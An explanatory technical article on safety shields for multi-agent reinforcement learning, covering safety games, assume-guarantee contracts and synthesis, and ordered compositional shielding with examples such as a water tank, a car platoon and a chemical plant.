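# Assume-guarantee contracts for synthesizing interacting shields

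## What is a shield, and why might several shields need an agreement between them?

A shield is a safety component that determines which actions a learning agent may take in each state. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the agent's surroundings and a formal specification of exactly what must never happen. When several agents act in the same space, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment, so their shields must be compatible. Assume-guarantee contracts are one way to make them compatible. The designer builds each shield under stated assumptions about the other agents and the environment, and each shield provides guarantees in return.

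The agents use reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Through trial and error, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. In this process the agent explores, meaning it tries actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of those actions do harm.

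Penalties alone do not rule out harmful outcomes. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) put two agents on each of four grid maps, gave each agent a target to reach, and raised the penalty for collisions. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns without information about the other, no penalty reliably prevented collisions, and on two maps the agents learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty. CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes the other agent into account where conflicts arise, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation runs, depending on the map. With a shield added, there were no collisions on any of the four maps.

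### Safety, liveness and the language of specifications

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy, while the shield must ensure that the tank never overflows or runs dry.

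A safety property, such as "the tank never overflows", requires that something bad never happens. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property, such as "every request for hot water eventually gets an answer", requires that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. No finite run can violate a liveness property; in this example, the answer may still come. With a deadline, the example becomes a safety property: "every request gets an answer within a minute" is violated once a request has waited a minute without an answer. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the definition of liveness precise and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

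Researchers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

| Formula | Reading | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at the next step |
| G p | always p | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
| GF p | infinitely often p | at every step, p still lies ahead or holds now |
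| p W q | p weak until q | p holds until q does, or forever if q never comes |

Some authors write ○, □ and ◇ for X, G and F. In the letter notation, the tank's upper limit is G(level < 100). The rule that a valve, once closed, stays closed for two more seconds is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), where each X moves one second ahead.

### The safety game

A shield has to block actions that could lead to a violation later, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve may add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to its 100-litre limit.

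Engineers find such actions by solving a safety game, in which the system tries to stay in safe states whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains the game with a drone that delivers a parcel between buildings while a southwest wind blows. The agent picks a direction, and the environment then picks the cell where the drone ends up from those the wind makes possible. The game does not use probabilities, so if the wind can push the drone into a wall, engineers assume it will do so at the worst moment.

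The solution works backwards from the disasters. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states, here the cells with buildings. Each round adds the states from which the agent can no longer be sure of escape:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a of the agent, some response of the environment leads from s into Dₖ}

In the drone example, the first round adds a cell next to a building where both of the drone's possible moves, north and east, may end in the wall. The second round adds cells from which the wind can force the drone into a cell added in the first round, and so on. The model has finitely many states, so eventually a round adds nothing new. The remaining states form the winning region W, the set of states from which the system has a strategy that meets the specification. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

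The shield follows directly from the winning region W. In a state s of W, it allows an action exactly if every possible response of the environment leads back into W. At least one such action always exists, since otherwise the computation would have removed s. This shield is the most permissive one, meaning that it allows every action from which safety can still be ensured. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) state in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that it is unique and equals the union of all shields for the same property. An engineer with a single agent therefore never has to choose between two shields for the same property, because their union is also safe and allows every action that either of them allows.

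An engineer can place the shield before the agent, where it provides a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both places, even a single shield's guarantee depends on the assumption that the environment behaves as modeled. Alshiekh and colleagues' game counts every run in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the system, so the shield is not required to keep such a run safe. For example, if the inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank, and the shield would still count as correct under this definition.

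### Why one shield for everybody does not scale

The simplest way to extend shielding to many agents is to treat them as a single player whose moves are joint actions, one action per agent. A central shield checks each joint action before it takes effect. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built such shields. Central shields are the least restrictive option because they can permit any joint action that keeps the whole group in the winning region.

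A central shield is hard to compute because the game is so large. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable takes ten values, three variables make 1,000 states and nine make a billion. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five moves, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for a row of three cars after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete.

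A central shield also needs communication while the agents are running. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) give two reasons in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. First, an agent's safe choices may depend on what the others are choosing at that moment. For instance, if an even number of agents must take some action, no agent can decide alone. Second, a shield may have to keep a record of past events, such as which valves are open, and it updates this record from the joint action. An agent that sees only the water flowing through another agent's valve cannot always tell a closed valve from an open one with no flow, so it may lose track of the shield's state.

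ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduced the first problem by giving each region of the map its own shield. With four agents in two navigation tasks, this prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes, compared with about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other without shields. But when an agent crosses a border between regions, the shields on both sides must allow the move, and a coordination step has to reconcile their outputs at run time. Robots with a poor radio link, or cars of different makes, may be unable to communicate for this step. They need local shields, each using what its own agent can observe.

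### An example with two agents and two actions

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a very small example to show what local shields can lose. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The result is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the reward is highest when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

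A central shield permits the three safe joint actions, including the best one. With local shields, each agent instead has a local mask, the set of actions its own shield allows at that moment. The agents do not communicate, so any action in one mask may be combined with any action in the other. The set of all these combinations is called an action rectangle. The three safe joint actions do not form a rectangle, because if both masks contain 0 and 1, the combinations also include the unsafe joint action (1,1).

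The cautious solution allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Agent 1 must then give up action 1, because agent 2 might choose it too, and agent 2 must give it up for the same reason. Only (0,0) remains, which is safe, but the team can never collect its best reward, however long it trains. In three of the six test environments that Adalat and colleagues used, including a warehouse where robots block each other's way, no such cautious shields existed for the chosen safety requirement.

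| Basis of the masks | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against every choice of the other | 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| Agent 2 commits to 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| Agent 1 commits to 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |

The two lower rows are both safe, and adding an action to either would make it unsafe. Their union, however, allows the unsafe pair (1,1) when the agents choose independently. The most permissive local masks, unlike the most permissive shield, are therefore not unique, and someone has to decide which agent gives way.

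Melcer and colleagues choose each agent's allowed actions with a procedure that starts from an arbitrary safe joint action and tries to add further actions, agent by agent, keeping each addition only if every resulting combination is safe. If the procedure starts from (0,0), the agent considered first gains the action 1 and the other stays at 0. They compare this effect to a right of way. The procedure does not take rewards into account, so (1,0) is allowed only if agent 1 happens to come first.

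### Contracts

The second row of the table depends on a commitment by agent 2, and a contract states such commitments explicitly. The expression ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G under the assumption A. This notation comes from program verification, where, according to *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019), Amir Pnueli first proposed this way of reasoning in 1985. The assumption is needed because other parts of a system can affect a component, and, according to *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), a component will rarely meet its specification in every possible environment.

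In verification, C is a finished program, and an engineer checks whether the triple is true of it. Brorholt and colleagues stress that with shields C does not exist yet, so the task is to compute a shield that ensures G wherever A holds. In the safety game, the assumption removes some of the opponent's moves. When agent 1 plays the 0/1 game alone against agent 2, agent 2 can answer with 0 or 1. Under the assumption G(p₂ = 0), where p₂ is agent 2's choice, agent 2 can answer only with 0, so agent 1's action 1 becomes safe.

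A contract is a set of assumptions and guarantees, one pair for each component. Adalat and colleagues write down only the guarantees, which they call local obligations: φ₁ for agent 1, φ₂ for agent 2, and so on. The assumption of each agent is then the conjunction of everybody else's obligations. All the obligations together must imply the global safety requirement, and the agents must be able to keep them. For the 0/1 game, φ₂ is G(p₂ = 0) and φ₁ can be the empty obligation "true", which gives two triples:

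⟨true⟩ agent 2 ⟨G(p₂ = 0)⟩ and ⟨G(p₂ = 0)⟩ agent 1 ⟨true⟩

Agent 2 can keep its obligation on its own because it alone chooses p₂. In larger contracts, two agents may each need the other's obligation to hold in order to keep their own, so Adalat and colleagues certify all of a contract's obligations together before any shield relies on them. The mirror-image contract, in which agent 1 commits to 0, is just as safe and excludes (1,0), so a designer can't choose between the two contracts on safety alone.

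### What an assumption can be about

How far a designer can trust an assumption depends on who or what has to make it true. Assumptions about another agent's shield are the most reliable. Whatever the agent has or hasn't learned, its shield blocks the actions that would break the assumption, as long as the shield is running and its own assumptions hold. In Brorholt and colleagues' row of cars, each car relies on the shield of the car behind it to prevent a rear-end crash. *VACS* (2026), a method for teams of reasoning agents, likewise builds each shield assuming that the other agents respect theirs.

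An assumption about another agent's learned behaviour has no such backing. Suppose agent 2 in the 0/1 game has no shield, but has learned from the reward to choose 0. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' agents still chose 5% of their actions by exploration during evaluation. If agent 2 explored at that rate and split its exploratory choices evenly between the two actions, it would choose action 1 in 2.5% of steps. If agent 1 relies on agent 2's habit and always chooses 1, the chance of at least one unsafe pair within 100 steps is above 90%. The habit also shifts during training, because every agent keeps adjusting its policy to the others.

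Other assumptions concern the uncontrolled environment, such as the inflow of the tank, the wind, or the front car in the row, which no agent in the model drives. No shield acts on these, so a designer can only state the assumption, compare it with what is known about the world, and watch for violations. A single reading above 2 litres per second is enough to show that the assumed limit on the inflow has been violated. But watching can't refute GF calm, the assumption that the wind drops infinitely often, because calm may still follow a storm of any length. GR(1), a class of specifications widely used for synthesis, allows both kinds of environment assumption.

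## What does it mean to build components that pursue their own goals without breaking each other's?

The two agents in the 0/1 game share a single safety requirement, but components often have goals of their own as well. For example, two programs that share a printer must never print at once, but each must also get its turn. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) studies how to compute two such components together, each with its own specification, so that neither depends on exactly how the other works.

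The designer starts with two programs, P₁ and P₂, that contain open choices. Refining P₁ means settling some of these choices, so the refined program P₁′ can only take steps that P₁ could also take. A scheduler R decides at every step which program moves next, and it is fair if both programs move infinitely often. The specifications Φ₁ and Φ₂ define what each program has to achieve.

Chatterjee and Henzinger compare three definitions of a solution. In the table, ∥ joins programs that run together, ⊨ means that every run satisfies the formula, and each condition must hold for every fair scheduler R.

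| Formulation | Conditions on P₁′ and P₂′ |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | P₁′ ∥ P₂′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ |
| Competitive | P₁′ ∥ P₂ ∥ R ⊨ Φ₁ and P₁ ∥ P₂′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ₂ |
| Assume-guarantee | P₁′ ∥ P₂ ∥ R ⊨ Φ₂ → Φ₁ and P₁ ∥ P₂′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ₁ → Φ₂ and P₁′ ∥ P₂′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ |

An unrefined program in a condition stands for every possible partner, because its open choices may be resolved in any way. The cooperative formulation requires only that the chosen pair meet both specifications. The competitive formulation requires each program to meet its specification with any partner. The assume-guarantee formulation requires the chosen pair to meet both specifications and, if a designer replaces either program, requires the remaining program to meet its own specification whenever the replacement meets its own. Every competitive solution is also an assume-guarantee solution, and every assume-guarantee solution is also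 a cooperative one.

### Why the two implications are not enough

The implications Φ₂ → Φ₁ and Φ₁ → Φ₂ are insufficient on their own. An implication also holds when its premise is false, so both can hold while both programs fail.

Suppose two computers exchange packets, and each has the goal of receiving infinitely often (Φ₁ for computer 1, Φ₂ for computer 2). Each sends one packet for every packet it receives. If computer 1 sends infinitely often, it must also receive infinitely often, so Φ₂ → Φ₁ holds whatever computer 2 does. Φ₁ → Φ₂ holds for the same reason. Yet neither computer sends the first packet, so both wait forever. Requiring the chosen pair to satisfy Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ rules this out. If at least one computer sends an initial packet without waiting, the exchange continues forever and all three conditions hold. Circular proofs can fail in the same way, so they also need extra conditions.

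A program can also make an implication true by forcing its partner to violate the assumption. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) give an example with requests and grants in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests, but never to repeat a request before a grant. If the assumption holds, the system must grant every request one step later. A system that never grants anything satisfies the implication, because after one request the environment must either repeat it before a grant or stop making requests, and both violate the assumption. They compare this to a coach who promises a win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

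### How the example of mutual exclusion leads to Peterson's protocol

Chatterjee and Henzinger's main example is mutual exclusion, in which only one of two programs may use a shared resource at a time. Program P₁ repeats these steps:

1. Set flag₁ to true, which signals a request, and set turn to 2.
2. Wait while some guard condition holds.
3. Use the resource for a finite time, then set flag₁ to false.
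4. Rest for any length of time, possibly forever, before the next request.

P₂ does the same with flag₂ and sets turn to 1. Φ₁ and Φ₂ both require that the two programs never use the resource at the same time. Φ₁ also requires that P₁ eventually gets the resource after each of its requests, and Φ₂ requires the same for P₂. The main open choice is the guard in step 2. Chatterjee and Henzinger provide eight candidates: either flag, either value of turn, or one flag combined with one value of turn.

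In one cooperative solution, P₁ waits while turn = 2, P₂ waits while turn = 1, and both programs always return for another request, so they strictly alternate. If P₂ instead makes a single request and then rests forever, turn eventually stays at 2 and P₁ never gets the resource again. The solution is fragile because P₁ depends on P₂ continuing to make requests, which Φ₂ does not require.

The competitive formulation has no solution. Once P₁ is using the resource, an arbitrary P₂ can have a guard that lets it use the resource too, which violates mutual exclusion. If P₁ avoids this by never using the resource, its own requests go unanswered.

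Chatterjee and Henzinger check each of the eight guards for P₁ under the assume-guarantee formulation. With seven of them, some version of P₂ and some fair scheduler can keep P₁ waiting forever while P₂ meets its own specification. The exception is the guard "flag₂ is true and turn = 2", because P₂ can then block P₁ only by leaving its own request open forever, which also violates Φ₂. Adding the mirror-image guard for P₂ gives Peterson's protocol, a textbook solution to mutual exclusion. However, the flags, the turn variable and the list of guards were all part of the input, so much of the design was already in place.

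### Secure equilibria

To find such pairs with an algorithm, Chatterjee and Henzinger model the two programs and the scheduler as players in a game. They use a concept from Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski (2004), in *Games with Secure Equilibria*. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get a better outcome by changing only its own strategy. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for players with two ranked aims: each player's main aim is to meet its own specification, and its lesser aim is to make the other player fail. If 1 stands for success and 0 for failure, with player 1's result written first, player 1 ranks the outcomes like this:

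(1,0) > (1,1) > (0,0) > (0,1)

In a winning secure equilibrium, the outcome is (1,1). Player 1 would prefer (1,0), so the pair of strategies is stable only if player 1 cannot reach (1,0) by changing its strategy. Any change that makes player 2 fail must therefore also make player 1 fail, so player 2's strategy ensures Φ₁ → Φ₂ against every strategy of player 1. The same argument with the players swapped gives Φ₂ → Φ₁. Chatterjee and Henzinger prove that assume-guarantee synthesis has a solution if and only if the game has a winning secure equilibrium from its starting state.

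They compute the states with such an equilibrium as follows, assuming a fair scheduler throughout:

1. Find U₁, the states from which player 1 can ensure Φ₁ alone, and U₂, the corresponding set for player 2.
2. Within U₁, find Z₁, the states from which player 1 and the scheduler together can satisfy Φ₁ and make Φ₂ fail. Player 2 has no means of retaliation there. Find Z₂ in the same way.
3. Remove Z₁ and Z₂. Among the remaining states, find those from which the two players together can satisfy both specifications without entering the removed states.

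Each step is an ordinary game between two opposing sides, so existing methods can solve it.

Secure equilibria are harder to handle with more than two players, because a unique best secure outcome always exists for two players but not, in general, for three. Chatterjee and Henzinger avoid this problem because their third player, the scheduler, can always be fair whatever the programs do. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) extends the definition to three programs, each of which must meet its specification as long as both others meet theirs, so a single faulty program can cancel another's guarantee even if the third behaves correctly. According to *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015), the definition no longer corresponds to secure equilibria when there are more than two players.

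### When programs cannot see each other's variables

The 2007 algorithm assumes that each program can read every variable, including the other's private ones. A local shield usually has less information. *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) proved that synthesizing distributed programs is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every temporal logic specification and every arrangement of programs, whether suitable programs exist.

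Even for two programs with separate inputs and no communication, no algorithm can always decide whether a specification can be met. *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) outlines the proof. For any Turing machine, an idealized computer, there is a specification that forces both programs to write out the machine's complete run until it halts. The specification compares the two outputs, and neither program can adjust its output to hide an error because it can't see the other program or know which of them goes first. Suitable programs therefore exist only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

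*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) shows exactly which fixed arrangements of communication links make distributed synthesis decidable. The problem is decidable if the programs to be built can be ordered so that each knows at least as much as the next. If two of them each receive information from the environment that the other cannot fully deduce, it is undecidable.

Communication between components does not remove the difficulty if messages can be lost. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two programs that exchange messages in rounds. At least one message arrives in each round, and each message contains everything its sender knows. Synthesis is still undecidable in general, because a sender may not know whether its latest message arrived. The paper proves that it is decidable exactly when the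 pattern of losses always lets the two programs agree on a common value again within a bounded time. Robots with a poor radio link may not meet that condition.

*Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) extended the assume-guarantee definition to programs with private variables. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a solution exists.

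| Specification | Bounded memory, all variables visible | Bounded memory, some hidden | Unbounded memory, all visible | Unbounded memory, some hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | undecidable |
| GR(1) | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

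No polynomial-time algorithm is known for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Synthesis can remain undecidable even when the specification is restricted to safety, but limiting the programs' memory makes it decidable. Bloem and colleagues' 2015 tool therefore limits each program to a few extra bits of memory, passes the conditions to a constraint solver, and raises the limit until it finds a solution. If no solution exists at any limit, the search may never end.

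In their experiments, the cooperative method produced a fragile version of the mutual exclusion protocol. When they changed P₁ to rest forever after using the resource, P₂ starved. When each program could read only the variables it should be able to read, the assume-guarantee method found only one solution, Peterson's protocol. They then gave P₂ an additional task. Computing the original pair and then a new P₂ took 74 seconds, while computing both from scratch with the additional task took 263 seconds.

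Assume-guarantee synthesis is more robust than cooperative synthesis, and it took less than twice as long in a test where two programs swap buffers. For buffers of size 8, it took 1,097 seconds, compared with 636 for the cooperative method. These programs are very small, though, so the times are little evidence that shields for large environments could be synthesized quickly enough.

### A rival based on sensible strategies

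An assume-guarantee solution can still react badly when a partner deviates. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) gives an example in which a device driver requests two kinds of task from a scheduler. One solution fixes an exact sequence of requests and grants. If either component deviates, the other makes it fail, the scheduler by refusing all further requests and the driver by constantly requesting both tasks. This solution satisfies the assume-guarantee conditions but would be useless in an operating system, where a driver may reasonably send its requests in a different order.

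Brenguier and colleagues also object that the two sides have to agree on a particular pair of strategies. For example, the computers that exchange packets have two solutions, because either one can be the one that sends a packet in advance. But if each computer follows the solution in which the other sends the advance packet, they deadlock. As with the safe joint actions of the 0/1 game, the set of solutions is not a rectangle.

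Their alternative rules out dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another succeeds against all the same partners and at least one more. The remaining strategies are called admissible. Assume-admissible synthesis looks for an admissible strategy for each player that succeeds against all admissible strategies of the others. The set of solutions is a Cartesian product of one set per player, so each player can choose from its own set independently.

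However, this guarantee depends on partners avoiding dominated strategies, which an agent that explores at random may not do. *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (Nayak and Schmuck, 2024) gives an example of a game that has no assume-admissible solution but does have another form of contract.

### From one strategy to a set of allowed actions

An agent's policy changes throughout training, and each change amounts to replacing a component. A designer of interacting shields therefore wants each component to be robust to the replacement of its partner. Under the assume-guarantee conditions, the system stays correct when P₂ is replaced, as long as the new version still meets Φ₂ alongside P₁′. A shield can enforce the safety part of Φ₂ for every new version.

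Classical synthesis, however, returns one strategy for each component. An agent restricted to a single strategy has nothing left to learn, so a shield must return a set of allowed actions instead. Nayak and Schmuck take a step in this direction by replacing the pair of strategies with a pair of specifications. In their introductory example, two players move a token around a graph, and each needs the token to visit its own vertex infinitely often. A further vertex is a trap where both fail. One secure equilibrium sends the token into the trap after a single deviation. Nayak and Schmuck instead give each player i, with partner j, the new specification

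ψᵢ ∧ (ψⱼ → Φᵢ)

where ψᵢ means that player i never moves the token into the trap. Each player can meet its new specification alone, and any two strategies that do so form a winning secure equilibrium. The obligation ψᵢ also works directly as a local mask, because it removes one move and leaves the others available. Here the obligations are easy to see, but in larger games an algorithm has to negotiate them.

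Shields need such separate obligations even when all agents share the same goal. If the only requirement is the global safety property Φ, then Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both Φ, and the implications become Φ → Φ, which is always true. Assume-guarantee synthesis then accepts every cooperative solution, however fragile. In the 0/1 game, it would accept a pair in which agent 1 always chooses 1 and agent 2 always chooses 0, but it would not guarantee safety if a new agent 2 sometimes chose 1. The local obligation G(p₂ = 0) rules out such a replacement.

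## How can shields be built one after another, each relying on the earlier ones?

Once every agent has its own obligation, such as G(p₂ = 0), a designer can compute the shields separately. Brorholt and colleagues' 2024 method does this without building a central shield. Melcer and colleagues split a central shield into local ones, so their method works only where computing the central shield is feasible.

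In the simplest version of the 2024 method, each local shield must work whatever the other agents do. If that is impossible, the designer puts the agents in an order, and each agent may rely on the guarantees of the agents before it.

### What one agent can see

A state of the whole system is a list of numbers, such as the speeds of all the cars in a row and the gaps between them. An agent observes only some of these numbers. The projection function projᵢ maps a state s to the numbers in s that agent i observes.

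Projecting the whole model onto agent i gives a smaller model whose states are agent i's observations and whose actions are agent i's actions. In this small model, action a can lead from observation o to observation o′ if, in the full model, some state that looks like o to agent i can lead to one that looks like o′ when agent i takes action a. The environment therefore controls the numbers hidden from agent i and the other agents' actions in the safety game on the small model. Some runs of the small model may be impossible in the full system, which can make the shield more cautious but never less safe.

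The designer must also translate the set of safe states into a set of safe observations. The obvious translation, which counts an observation as safe if at least one safe state produces it, can let the agents reach an unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues show this with a version of the 0/1 game in which each of two agents sets one bit of the state and observes only that bit. As before, only (1,1) is unsafe. Agent 1 observes 0 in the safe state (0,0) and 1 in the safe state (1,0), so both observations count as safe. Agent 1's shield therefore allows both actions, as does agent 2's, and together the agents can reach (1,1).

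The method therefore uses the restricted projection, which requires every state behind an observation to be safe. If φ is the set of safe states, the two versions are:

- Ordinary projection: {o : some state s with projᵢ(s) = o is in φ}
- Restricted projection: {o : every state s with projᵢ(s) = o is in φ}

Under the restricted projection, observation 1 is no longer safe, because (1,1) also looks like 1 to agent 1. Each agent has to leave its bit at 0, which is again the cautious solution of the 0/1 game. The two projections agree when φ concerns only numbers the agent observes. Designers usually pick such local properties because the agent can then tell exactly whether its property holds.

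### How local shields combine

Suppose the designer splits the global property φ into one property φᵢ for each agent, so that φ holds whenever all the φᵢ hold. A local shield for agent i is a shield for that agent's small model, and it keeps the agent's observations inside the restricted projection of φᵢ. The agents run their local shields in parallel without communicating, so the possible joint actions in any state form an action rectangle.

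Brorholt and colleagues prove that this combination is safe whenever all the local shields exist. Suppose a run of the full system violated φᵢ even though agent i obeyed its shield. Removing the numbers agent i cannot see from every state would give a run of agent i's small model. That run would also obey the shield, because the shield depends only on observations. But the unsafe state would give an observation outside the restricted projection, and the local shield makes such observations unreachable, so the violation cannot occur. This step would fail with the ordinary projection, because an unsafe state can look the same as a safe one. The argument holds whatever the other agents do, so it applies to every agent at once.

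### Why the local shields may not exist

One of the two test environments is a platoon of cars driving one behind another. The front car brakes, coasts or accelerates at random, and a learning agent drives each of the other cars. Every gap between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

If each agent had to ensure this whole property, there would be no local shields. A car cannot always stop the one behind from hitting it, because it can pull away only until it reaches the car in front. The restricted projection has the same problem. An agent that observes only the gap ahead can never rule out a crash elsewhere in the row, so no observation is safe.

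Before the cars start driving, they need to agree on who is responsible for which gap. The natural choice is to make each car responsible for the gap ahead of it. If dᵢ is the gap in front of car i, then φᵢ is 0 < dᵢ < 200. A car can ensure this on its own by keeping enough distance to brake in time, and it is safe from behind because the car there has the same responsibility. Once the designer has divided the property this way, the platoon needs no further assumptions. The first agent in any order is not allowed any assumptions, and Brorholt and colleagues use the same shield for all the cars.

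The other test environment, a chemical plant, does need assumptions. Its ten production units each have a tank, and they pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. Every half second, each unit's agent decides which of the unit's three inlets to open, but it cannot close the outlets. It observes only its own tank and a timer. All the tanks must stay below 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

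Unit 9 cannot ensure this by itself. One consumer can draw from it through two pipes, while only one of its inlets comes from an external provider. Each flow varies between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. When both pipes are drawing, unit 9 loses at least 4.3 litres per second and receives at most 3.15 from the provider. It therefore needs material from other units, but the original property does not prevent those units from running empty.

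Brorholt and colleagues therefore strengthen the property so that no unit may run empty. Every unit must then guarantee 0 < vᵢ < 50, where vᵢ is the volume in its tank. Units 1 to 3 buy from external providers and need no assumptions. Units 4 and 5 assume that units 1 to 3 never run out, and so on up to units 9 and 10.

### The ordered rule

The general rule numbers the agents from 1 to n and allows agent i to assume the guarantee φⱼ of agent j only if j is smaller than i. In the notation for contracts, each agent has to satisfy

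⟨φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁⟩ agent i ⟨φᵢ⟩

The designer computes agent i's shield in three steps:

1. Take the full model and delete every move that the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁ forbids. For agent 1, delete nothing.
2. Project the remaining model to agent i's observations.
3. Solve the safety game for φᵢ on this small model.

If all n local shields exist, their combination is a shield for the whole property.

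Step 1 uses the most permissive shield instead of the shields that the earlier agents run. This makes the result unique. It also means that agent i's shield depends only on what the earlier agents guarantee, so an engineer can give agent 1 a different shield for φ₁ without recomputing the others.

Taken literally, though, step 1 requires computing a shield on the full state space, which the method is meant to avoid. The designer can instead write the assumption directly into the small model, removing only moves that the earlier guarantees certainly exclude. This works because a local shield remains safe even if its small model contains too many moves. In the plant, for example, the model for unit 4 can leave out the case in which an open inlet from unit 1 delivers nothing. An inlet from another unit is then as reliable as one from an external provider. Brorholt and colleagues needed only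 two different shields for all ten units, one for units with a single outlet and one for units with two.

### Why the rule is sound

The proof takes the agents in order. Agent 1's shield has no assumptions, so φ₁ holds in the full system by the argument for local shields.

Suppose that the shields of agents 1 to i−1 together ensure φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁. Their combination is then a shield for these guarantees, so the most permissive shield for the same guarantees allows every move that the combination allows. The combination therefore allows no move that the designer deleted in step 1, and agent i operates in a system with at most the moves that remained.

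Agent i's shield ensures φᵢ in the system with all the remaining moves. Removing moves cannot create a new path to an unsafe state, so the shield also ensures φᵢ when the earlier agents use their actual shields. The guarantees φ₁ to φᵢ then hold together. The same argument applies to agent i+1, whose shield only removes moves and so preserves the earlier guarantees. After agent n, all the guarantees hold, and so does the global property.

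Each step of the proof uses only guarantees already established. If agents 1 and 2 relied on each other's guarantees, the proof could not establish either one first. Such circular reasoning can lead to false conclusions, as with the two computers that each wait for the other's first packet.

### What the order costs

The rule cannot handle agents that need each other's guarantees. If two units in the plant supplied each other, each might be able to avoid running empty only as long as the other did. Both would then need to assume the other's guarantee, but under any numbering only the later unit can do so.

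An order can also lower the reward, because it determines which agent must restrict its actions. In the 0/1 game, the team loses its best joint action if the order makes agent 1 guarantee that it will choose 0, and the rule includes no check that would alert the designer to this loss.

The designer has to find the guarantees by hand, which the paper calls "an art". In the platoon, the guarantees follow directly from the global property. In the plant, someone had to notice that unit 9 depends on its suppliers and that a stricter property for all the units would solve the problem. A poor choice is not dangerous as long as the guarantees together imply the global property. If a guarantee is too demanding for its agent, the computation finds no local shield, and the designer has to try again before any agent starts to learn.

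### Training the agents in order

Shields determine which actions are safe, but the agents still have to learn which safe actions are good. Brorholt and colleagues use cascading learning, which trains one agent at a time, so no agent has to adapt to others that are still changing.

They first work out which agents affect which. Agent i depends on agent j if a change in agent j's policy alone can change the probability of anything agent i observes. The dependency graph has one node per agent and an arrow from i to j wherever i depends on j. Training then proceeds as follows:

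1. Choose an agent with no outgoing arrows.
2. Train it to minimize its own cost, with its shield active, while the agents that have not been trained yet act at random.
3. Fix its policy, treat it as part of the environment from then on, and remove its node and all arrows to it.
4. Repeat until no agents are left. If every remaining agent still has an outgoing arrow, the graph contains a cycle and the method fails.

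The shields help prevent such cycles. Without them, a unit in the plant depends on its suppliers, which may run empty, and on the units it supplies, which draw on its tank. With the shields, the suppliers never run empty, so each unit depends only on those it supplies. Units 9 and 10 then depend only on the consumers, units 6 to 8 only on units 9 and 10, and so on. Training therefore starts at unit 10 and works back to unit 1, while the chain of safety assumptions runs from unit 1 to unit 10.

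If the graph has no cycles, each agent trains in-distribution, meaning that every sequence of observations is as likely in training as it will be when all the agents use their final policies. When agent i trains, the agents it depends on already have their final policies. The other agents act randomly, but their actions do not affect what agent i observes because it does not depend on them.

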